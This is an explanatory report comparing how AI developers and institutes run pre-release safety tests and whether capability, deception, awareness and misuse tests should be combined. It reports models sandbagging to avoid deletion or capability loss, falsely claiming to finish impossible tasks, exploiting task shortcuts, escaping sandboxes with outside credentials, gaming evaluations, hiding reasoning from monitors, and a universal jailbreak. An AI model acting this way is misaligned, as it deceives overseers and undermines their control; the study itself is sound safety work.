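# Pre-deployment safety evaluation of AI models: separate tests or one combined framework

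## What do pre-release safety tests measure, and what could it mean to combine them?

Pre-deployment safety evaluation means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its developer releases it. The developer's staff do much of the testing, and government institutes and independent research groups do some. Most of the models tested are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and now also operate software, keep notes and work through tasks with many steps. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

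Pre-release safety tests fall into families that each measure one kind of property. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, deception tests measure whether it misleads people, situational-awareness tests measure what it knows about itself and its surroundings, and misuse scenarios measure how much it helps someone who wants to cause harm. Researchers developed these families largely separately, and some now propose merging them. "Merging" can mean at least six things, and the merits of each depend on what the tests measure.

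### Four families of test

In a typical capability evaluation, a model tries to break into a cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites one such test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Other capability evaluations are more like written exams. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of WMDP, a benchmark (a standard set of questions with a standard way of marking) for the chemistry and biology knowledge that a chatbot can supply.

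In a deception test, the model can either mislead someone or be honest. In a well-known test by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), the model plays a trader with inside information, and the evaluators watch whether it trades on the information and then covers up what it did. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the documented cases of strategic deception, in which a system selects a misleading output because it advances some objective. The paper contrasts this with behavioural deception, such as a made-up citation, which is a side effect of training.

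The two can look identical from outside. Shi and colleagues imagine a model that falsely tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. The model may have no better information, it may have learned in training that agreement earns approval, or the user's false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. To tell these apart, evaluators vary the incentive to deceive, read the model's written reasoning, compare its promises with its later actions, or probe its internal states. Benchmarks cover deception unevenly. All 50 in the survey by Shi and colleagues test for fabrication, but only nine test for the omission of relevant information, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading.

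Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. Evaluators usually measure it with the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024). In some items, the model must judge whether a text comes from a test or from real use. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2025), the results show that models can recognise evaluation contexts and their own deployment conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind divides situational awareness into three parts: knowing facts about language models, using those facts to achieve a goal, and seeking out new ones. Such knowledge is harmless by itself, but evaluators care about it because a model that recognises a test (evaluation awareness) could behave differently there, and could even underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

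Misuse scenarios involve a user who intends harm. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI system to play that user against twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain. The imagined attacker has general scientific literacy but no expertise or laboratory. The attacking system escalates its requests over several turns and adapts them to the model's replies. The researchers score how well the model's defences hold and, in a separate exercise, how usable the dangerous content is when a model complies.

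### Can it, would it, and does anything stop it?

The four families cover three questions. Capability evaluations test whether the model can do a harmful thing, propensity evaluations test whether it would do it given the choice, and safeguard evaluations test whether the safeguards would stop it or the person using it. A deception test is a propensity evaluation, while a misuse scenario usually mixes propensity with safeguards, since a request can fail because the model declines it or because a filter around the model blocks it. Jin and colleagues separate the two and find that silent blocking by the surrounding service reached a rate of 78.6% in their tests, all of which a careless reader could have mistaken for refusals by the model.

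*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a capability is something a system would reliably succeed at if it "tried". A genuine success shows that a model has the ability, but a failure may mean only that it lacked the right tools, enough time or any inclination to use it. For example, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system with strong communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate, which may do badly on persuasion tasks despite its skill. Evaluators therefore look for a model's best performance, and those who want an upper bound on the danger have to rule out as many of the other explanations for failure as they can.

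They do this through elicitation, which means trying to draw out a model's strongest performance. Much of the work goes into the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software through which the model carries out the test. When UK AISI raised the budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text in which models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should report such a score as performance under one harness and budget, not as the best the model can do. It also reports that its model GPT-5.5 does better on long cyber tasks when the harness preserves the relevant context as the record grows.

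Strong elicitation can also mislead, because a model can score well by cheating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes exploited shortcuts in the tasks, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

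Tests for deception need the opposite approach. Coaching a model until it lies shows only that it can lie, which is a capability we already expect of modern language models. The open question is what the model does when nobody has told it to deceive and it could be honest. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, distinguish the upper bounds on a model's abilities from its default patterns of behaviour. A model can have an ability without using it by default. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

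Tests of "ordinary behaviour" can include difficult circumstances. A good deception test gives the model some temptation to deceive, and *PropensityBench* (2025) deliberately puts models under pressure. Evaluators try not to dictate the answer, but it is then difficult to test a wide enough range of situations. A single genuine success can establish that a model has a capability, but a single honest reply shows very little about its honesty, because the model may act differently when more is at stake.

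The statistics differ as well. Capability tests often rest on item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of success rises with ability θ and falls with the difficulty b of the item. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) instead gives each item an interval, from b<sub>l</sub> to b<sub>u</sub>, because a model can fail a task by having too much or too little of a tendency. For example, a model with too much risk aversion may never act, and one with too little may act rashly. The paper uses instructions to shift a model along a scale from −3 to +3, then estimates its position from its responses. "Higher is more dangerous" is thus a reasonable first reading of a capability score but often the wrong reading of a propensity score, which matters for any attempt to combine the two into one number.

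The properties are still not independent in practice. Grey and Segerie give the example of truthfulness, which requires a model both to know the facts and to report them honestly. A model that becomes more truthful may have become more honest, or may only have learned more facts. *PropensityBench* reports that a model's general capability is largely decoupled from its propensity for unsafe behaviour, which suggests that evaluators cannot infer one from the other.

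Safeguard evaluations also test for the strongest performance, but by the attacker rather than the model. For GPT-5.5, UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that got past the protections on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that carried the pattern from one turn to the next. Testers with less skill or a smaller budget might have reported that the same safeguards held. A report of a safeguard result therefore needs to describe the attacker, just as a report of a capability result needs to describe the harness.

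In a related type of test, the control evaluation, the model itself is the attacker. Evaluators check whether monitors and restrictions would hold if the model tried to get round them. Grey and Segerie recommend testing for the highest capabilities and the worst propensities at once. This type of test already combines the three questions in one exercise.

### How the field came to divide the tests

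The division between what a model can do and what it would do became standard with *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper divides evaluations into those for dangerous capabilities and those for alignment, which test a model's propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended.

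Shevlane and colleagues include both deception and situational awareness in their list of nine dangerous capabilities. The entry for deception covers the skills needed to deceive well, such as keeping track of what to withhold. Alignment evaluations test whether the model uses those skills, so Grey and Segerie treat deception twice, once as a capability and once as a propensity. Shevlane and colleagues also classify a model's resistance to malicious users under alignment, though a later writer would probably put part of it under safeguards.

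They expected alignment to be the harder of the two to evaluate. If a model says it does not object to being shut down, they noted, that does not show what it would do given a real opportunity to prevent it. They also saw some connection between the two categories. They thought the riskiest scenarios would involve several dangerous capabilities together, and they called for research into which combinations would be worst.

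Industry guidance has since gone into much more detail on capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from December 2024, sorts tests by objective into three types:

- Maximal capability evaluations look for the upper limit of a harmful ability. Developers generally run them after the model has learned to follow instructions and before they add protections, using every tool that fits the threat they have in mind, including further training.
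- Safeguard evaluations measure what harm remains possible once the protections are in place. Developers repeat them when the model, its tools or the protections change, and work mainly by varying the prompts.
- Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not. One group might attempt steps of a pathogen protocol with a frontier model while another has only a web search, and the difference between them indicates the added risk.

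The last type of test measures a model's effect on a person. CSET describes this as asking whether a model is useful, as distinct from whether it is capable, and the answers can differ. It cites a study of biological attack planning in which participants' own expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

This taxonomy doesn't cover deception or situational awareness. All three types are built around a human who might do damage with the model's help, and none around a model that might mislead its testers, even though the Forum's brief takes a broad view of safety that includes "capabilities or behaviors" and unintended harm as well as misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) went slightly further, noting that some developers use similar processes to assess a model's ability to deceive and undermine control, but it left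 alignment outside its scope. The Forum's *Publications* page, with entries up to July 2026, lists no newer general taxonomy of evaluations. OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 also leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment or propensity. The industry has therefore written fairly settled guidance for only two of the four families that a combined framework would merge.

### Evaluations and assessments

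Every release decision involves some combining, because the developer has to make one decision from many test results. OpenAI distinguishes an evaluation, which is a particular test or measurement, from an assessment, which is a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. For example, a score on a biology benchmark is an evaluation, while the conclusion that a new model adds no risk beyond models already on the market is an assessment. An assessment may also draw on interviews, documents and expert opinion. Grey and Segerie instead reserve "benchmark" for the single instrument and use "evaluation" for the whole protocol.

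The same kind of evaluation can serve different assessments, and the Frontier Model Forum describes three common ones. In a relative assessment, developers compare the new model with an older one already judged safe. If the new model is too capable for that comparison to show it is safe, they may turn to a bottleneck assessment, which checks whether the model has specific abilities that a novice would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory skill. If no bottleneck remains, they can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end. Each step replaces an assumption with a more direct and more expensive test. The Forum adds that in practice developers often don't follow this order and instead run different tests in parallel or in repeated rounds.

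### Six ways to combine

An integrated suite is a set of tests from several families that evaluators design, run or report under one framework. The term is loose, and the projects it covers combine quite different things.

Some frameworks combine tests by using a shared protocol. Jin and colleagues test knowledge, defence and harm on the same models, in one run and on fixed scales, because a regulator cannot compare products using results from different models, scales and procedures.

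Others use joint scenarios, in which the harmful outcome occurs only if several properties are present together. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds twenty such scenarios, each from one misaligned motive, one harmful capability and one means of evading monitoring. A case counts as a failure only if the model completes the harmful task and the monitor misses it.

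A cross-check is a more modest step, in which evaluators use one result to interpret another. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and, in about half of the samples, found signs that the model suspected an alignment test. This makes the good result less reassuring.

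Evaluators can also combine results after testing, in how they present the numbers. Huang and colleagues multiply scores for motive, capability and evasion into a single score. Jin and colleagues report a profile, which is a fixed set of results shown side by side. They refuse to add the results up, arguing that an ability estimate, a rubric score and a proportion have no common unit.

Results from separate tests can support a single safety argument, called a safety case. For example, Google DeepMind used separate tests of situational awareness and stealth to argue that a model was unable to scheme against its developers.

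Finally, combining tests may mean making one organisation responsible for the assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which one outside organisation assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered internal use, not public release, but a developer could give a single body the same role before a launch.

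A developer can adopt any one of these without the others. Jin and colleagues share a protocol but keep their tests separate. They measure harm on a dedicated set of questions, because a model with nearly perfect defences would otherwise give too few harmful replies to score. Huang and colleagues compute their composite score from 29 tasks, most of them from established benchmarks, and use the joint scenarios only afterwards, to check whether the score predicts anything. DeepMind's argument needed no composite score. Publishing the results in a single report may involve even less. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has chapters on cyber offence, persuasion and deception, and a report arranged this way could use a different method in each chapter. Evidence for one way of combining tests is therefore not evidence for the others. If a composite score predicted failures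 very well, a developer would have a reason to compute it but would still not know whether one team or five should run the tests behind it.

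## How do AI developers and government institutes arrange these tests now?

Developers already report most of their pre-release tests together in a new model's system card. Within the card, they keep most types of test separate, often with different outside testers for each. They also give the types unequal weight. Their safety frameworks set most thresholds for capabilities, so a capability result can trigger new safeguards under those frameworks. A result on deception or situational awareness more often changes how much the developer trusts its other results.

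### Inside the system cards

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on harmful requests, resistance to attack, health, hallucinations, alignment, monitorability and "preparedness", OpenAI's word for its work on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The monitorability chapter covers whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering.

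The alignment chapter covers both deception and evaluation awareness. Two tests check whether the model deceives users, one in coding work and one with a broken search tool. For evaluation awareness, OpenAI measures "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored. A narrower measure, "oversight gaming", counts only cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result.

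Misuse tests appear in several places. One chapter reports how the model handles difficult conversations modelled on real use, and another reports how well it resists jailbreaks. In the hardest jailbreak test, automated attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within the attacker's budget. The test leaves out the classifiers (automatic filters) that OpenAI adds in production, so it measures only one layer of protection. Judging whether a real attacker would succeed also requires evidence on the other layers.

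Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, starts with the tests under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. These cover chemical and biological weapons, AI research, and the risk from misalignment. The card then covers cyber capabilities, harmful requests and "agentic safety", or how the model behaves when it operates software, as separate areas.

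A single area can include more than one family of tests. Under agentic safety, Anthropic measured how well a model could plan and run a covert influence campaign, using a version with reduced safety training. Because that version is less likely to refuse, the misuse scenario becomes a test of capability. The same area includes tests of whether Opus 5.5 refuses malicious requests, which only make sense with the safety training left in. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

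In November Anthropic released a more capable model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. One set of capability results can therefore serve both products, but each needs its own safeguard evaluation.

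Google DeepMind summarises its results in a model card and gives them in full in a separate safety report. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information (CBRN), cybersecurity, machine learning research, and harmful manipulation. It also takes an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. For the Gemini 3 launch, Google gave UK AISI early access and obtained assessments from Apollo Research and other firms. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes pre-release testing of one Gemini 4 version with the US government.

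xAI draws the line between behaviour and capability most plainly. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) first measures "safety-relevant behaviors" under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. A separate assessment then covers dual-use capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

| Developer and model | Main areas, reported separately | Who tested | Areas with thresholds | Use of one family's results to interpret another's |
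|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Harmful requests; resistance to attack; alignment, including deception and metagaming; monitorability; severe-harm capabilities | OpenAI; UK AISI on alignment and monitorability; Apollo Research on alignment; Gray Swan on prompt injection | Biology and chemistry; cyber; AI self-improvement | OpenAI qualifies its alignment results with its findings on evaluation awareness and monitoring |
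| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Biology and chemistry; AI research; misalignment risk; cyber; harmful requests; agentic safety | Anthropic; outside testers on AI research | Biology and chemistry; AI research. Misalignment gets a risk rating | Models' behaviour in cyber tests made Anthropic less certain about misalignment |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | CBRN; cyber; machine learning research; harmful manipulation; misalignment, as an exploratory area | Google; UK AISI; Apollo Research and other firms | The four domains, with exploratory levels for misalignment | Google considers situational awareness and stealth together when it assesses misalignment |

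### Why capability results trigger the decisions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of concern, High and Critical, which it applies to biology and chemistry, to cybersecurity, and to AI self-improvement (a model's ability to advance AI research). Astra was the first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

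Because of that finding, OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, tightened access to them and monitored every internal use in which the model could operate tools. Its framework requires safeguards at this level even for use inside the company, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply. For outside users, it first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers.

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates capability tests that bear directly on a threshold from those that only add background. For biology, it lists the evaluations for the High level, then those for the Critical level, and then "additional informational assessments". The cyber and self-improvement parts make a similar distinction.

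OpenAI tests for AI self-improvement in two stages, according to the card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the first stage, the model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and write small programs that run faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip. In the second, it has to cut the time needed to train a small language model, improve an existing model within a fixed budget, and compete on machine learning problems. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and that GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

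Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. It placed Opus 5.5 only at CB-1, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model below CB-2. For AI research, Anthropic considered whether the model could substitute for its scientists and engineers and whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and concluded that neither was the case.

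These thresholds leave a lot to judgement. To test Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had expert teams use it to work on difficult scientific problems. According to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 13 of the 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agrees but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have counted as reaching it.

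He disputes the decision on AI research more strongly. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, so he argues that Anthropic could hardly be confident it was below a doubling. The objection has some force, although METR's estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considers reasonably close in capability. The fixed threshold did not settle the decision in this case, though such thresholds do make a developer's decisions easier to criticise.

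Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability. It first identifies the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risk "without additional mitigations". Google then tests for those levels throughout a model's life and plans protections for when a model reaches them. A filter that blocks every dangerous request doesn't lower the level that the underlying model has reached.

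All three frameworks are close to Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb, which judges a model's danger by its capabilities. This is a cautious starting point, because developers don't have to prove that a model is misaligned before adding protections. It also means that the decision to add protections depends heavily on how well testers elicit the model's capabilities.

### What deception and awareness results change

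A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on a test, could score below a capability threshold it can actually reach. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework listed sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards as "research categories", which were risks for further study and did not have the High and Critical thresholds of the main categories.

By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced "blocking alignment evaluations", which it runs before Astra models become broadly available to its staff as coding agents and which can delay that internal use. OpenAI introduced them while it was strengthening its controls after a security incident and in response to Astra's growing cyber capabilities. In effect, a capability result made the alignment tests more important, because a model that can break into well-protected systems could do much more damage if it ignored its instructions.

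OpenAI cites its alignment results as evidence in favour of releasing Astra publicly. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag undetected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Together, these results suggest that misalignment is less likely in Astra but harder to detect. OpenAI stresses that the evidence that it is harder to detect comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

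Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain that readers should interpret the alignment results alongside the remaining failures, the signs of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. This cross-checks the families of tests in words, but OpenAI doesn't adjust the alignment scores for evaluation awareness, and it would be hard to know how large an adjustment to make.

Anthropic goes further and gives misalignment an overall risk rating. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". By the release of Fable 5.1 in September, the rating for Anthropic's models had risen to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These evaluations were meant to measure the models' capabilities, but they also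 provided evidence about how the models would behave.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and the 5.2 models despite the higher rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August bases the rating on an argument about the chance that a model is misaligned, its ability to act covertly and the monitoring that might catch it. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Deception results thus affect a release decision through a judgement about overall risk, and no fixed score would block the release.

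Google has come closest to setting a threshold for situational awareness. The February 2025 version of its framework defined "instrumental reasoning" levels for misalignment. A model reaches the first level when its situational awareness and stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight) are together strong enough that Google can no longer rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google suggested responding with automatic monitoring of the model's chain of thought. These levels are still capability thresholds, because they concern a model's ability to deceive its overseers rather than its tendency to do so.

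xAI did set a threshold for a tendency. Its framework of August 2025 made it a condition of deployment that a model lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief. This shows that a developer can attach a release rule to a deception test. But a limit of one half is very lenient, and a model that recognised the benchmark could pass it by being honest only there.

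Anthropic tested whether its models would escape from a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software). It gave them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

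The improvement could come from better training, from the model's suspicion that it was being tested, or from both. Opus 5.5 expressed that suspicion less often and still escaped in only 3.3% of scenarios, which suggests that suspicion is not the whole explanation. This evidence is weak because the models differ in other ways and a model can suspect a test without stating it.

Capability results can also be less reliable when a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning it recognises that it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Outside testers reached different conclusions. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with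 threats. Thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, and points to possible signs of sandbagging in SecureBio's and UK AISI's work.

A simpler explanation is that the testers used different tasks and harnesses. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. If thezvi is right, OpenAI could be underestimating how close the model is to the Critical level in biology. That possibility makes evaluation awareness relevant to a threshold defined only by biological capability.

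### How outside testers divide the work

The outside testers are specialised too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Apollo Research worked on alignment and Gray Swan tested prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. For GPT-6.2, Sequitur Research and SecureBio worked on biology, and Irregular worked on cybersecurity. This lets specialists design the tests, which matters a great deal in a field like biology, but each firm sees only part of the model's behaviour. METR's pilot across four companies was an exception because one organisation assessed the whole risk from misaligned agents.

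UK AISI has a broader scope than any of these firms, but it also divides its work internally. Under its 2025 research agenda, some teams specialise in a domain of risk, such as cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, or autonomous systems, while others work across domains on safeguards, control and alignment. Specialists run the tests, but the different families of tests share methods, because the institute also has researchers who study evaluation methods and elicitation for use in many kinds of test.

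Developers then report the institute's findings under their own headings. The Astra card has one UK AISI section in the alignment chapter and another in the monitorability chapter. For GPT-6.2, the institute also tested cyber capabilities and placed the model at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's newest models, Help Net Security names UK AISI, METR and a group called Frontier Design as outside testers of the underlying model. Readers of the cards can see what the institute found in each area but have to work out how those findings relate.

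### One report on many models

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, tested open and proprietary models from American and Chinese developers for the first edition of its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from July 2025. The tests covered seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The report allows comparisons between companies, whereas a system card mostly compares a new model with the same company's older ones.

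The framework also gives deception the same kind of threshold as a dangerous capability. A yellow line serves as an early warning, and a red line marks intolerable risk. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable. Models between the two lines need stronger protections and a controlled release. A model that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further until the risk is under control.

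In the 2025 edition, every model was in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for deception and self-replication, although some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

The report found that no recent model had crossed a red line. This is a joint conclusion only in a limited sense, because it summarises separate verdicts that happened to agree. It doesn't establish whether a model rated yellow for both persuasion and deception is more dangerous than a model rated yellow for just one. For each risk, the laboratory considers the setting in which a model operates, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible, but it does not combine the results across risk areas.

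Version 1.5, from February 2026, concentrates on five areas: cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It adds harder cyber scenarios and a study of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave more widely. The researchers also tested agents that extend their own memory and tools, and tried ways to reduce the risks they found. Biology, chemistry and collusion are not among the update's five areas, so coverage changed between versions despite the shared framework. The laboratory does not control the release of other companies' models, so a red result for one of them would amount to a recommendation.

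## When does the result of one test depend on another?

When a report lists separate verdicts, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's does, readers sometimes can't interpret one verdict without evidence from another test. A low score on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model tried to do well, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone whether it did. They also need deception tests, which provide evidence about whether the model would deceive them. But a model that recognises a deception test may behave well there and differently elsewhere, so evaluators need evidence about evaluation awareness too.

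This is the main argument for cross-checks between families of tests. It applies mostly to low scores, which developers may cite as a reason for lighter protections. A genuine success establishes a capability whatever the model's motives, so OpenAI did not need a sandbagging test to place GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in cybersecurity.

A model can also score low without deceiving anyone, by refusing to answer. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests, but scored higher on the questions they did answer. It therefore compares models on scores corrected for refusals. The correction is imperfect because the refused questions may be harder than the rest, but evaluators can at least count refusals. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

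### When evaluators can trust a model's behaviour

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the alignment researcher Hubinger (2023) sets out what evaluators must assume to trust each type of test. In the simplest type, they give the model tasks and observe what it does. The results are trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the test. Hubinger argues that evaluators need a reason to believe this from something other than tests of the same type. In practice, he thinks they would probably have to believe that the model has no situational awareness.

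More realistic tests may not be enough for very advanced models. A cautious model could assume it is being tested until it sees something evaluators cannot fake. Hubinger's example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, is a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise.

For capability tests, evaluators can avoid much of this problem by first training the model on the task, which should remove any deliberate underperformance. This works less well with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts. If the model never tries the action that would succeed, there is nothing to reward. Hubinger calls this "exploration hacking".

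Evaluators can prevent exploration hacking by training the model on worked examples drawn from the same source as the test questions. To keep underperforming, the model would then need to influence how training changes it, which is called "gradient hacking". Hubinger expects this to be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust such tests until models are well beyond human ability. But someone has to produce the worked examples, and for some advanced tasks people can recognise a good answer but can't write one.

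Training a model on the task doesn't help with deception tests, because those tests are meant to show what the model does by default. Hubinger concluded that researchers had trustworthy methods for testing capabilities but not for testing alignment. He hoped they could eventually examine a model's internal workings instead, but acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure reliably whether researchers had understood those workings.

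His account implies that cross-checks are not always necessary, because evaluators who train the model on the task may not need a deception test to interpret the result. It also implies that one behavioural test is a weak check on another, because a model that games the first could also game the second. A better check uses a different kind of evidence, such as the model's written reasoning, its internal states or the effect of further training.

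Apollo Research's *Our Current Policy Positions* (2024) gives deception an even wider role, describing it as a "horizontal layer" that underlies a system's other risks and can amplify and hide them. For example, a model could deceive its evaluators during a test of its cyberattack abilities, which would make the result unreliable. On this view, deception affects how evaluators interpret the results in every risk area, so they should not treat it as one more area alongside biology and cybersecurity.

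Apollo specialises in deception tests, so it has some incentive to stress their importance, but its reasoning seems right to me. How much this matters depends on whether models actually underperform on tests deliberately.

### Do models underperform on purpose?

Some models have done so in tests that gave them a reason to. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note stated that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

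*Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities it could use for a long-term goal. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 strategically underperformed too.

Apollo tested GPT-5.5 with and without telling it that high scores might block its release. Lower accuracy when the model was told this would have been evidence of sandbagging, but its accuracy was much higher.

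According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the model scored 100% in both conditions on two versions of a question-and-answer test. On a third task, it scored 99.6% despite an incentive to score below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model Apollo tested that did not sandbag (deliberately underperform) on any task in this group.

On the third task, the incentive that made the test informative also seems to have made the model suspect it was being tested. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of suspicion in the model's reasoning in 52% of the samples with the incentive and in 0% of those without it. In some samples, the model explicitly called the task a sandbagging or deception evaluation.

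The suspicion that the model expressed can't explain its good performance. If the model had answered correctly only because it suspected a test, its accuracy should have been lower in the 48% of samples where it expressed no suspicion. But it scored 99.6% overall, so even if every error came from those samples, its accuracy among them would still have been about 99%. However, the model could have been suspicious in those samples without writing it down.

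When Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed to have completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. A model can lie about its work and still do its best on test questions. Evaluators who use a deception test to interpret a capability score need one that measures sandbagging in particular, because a general honesty score could lead them to distrust an accurate capability score or trust one that sandbagging has lowered.

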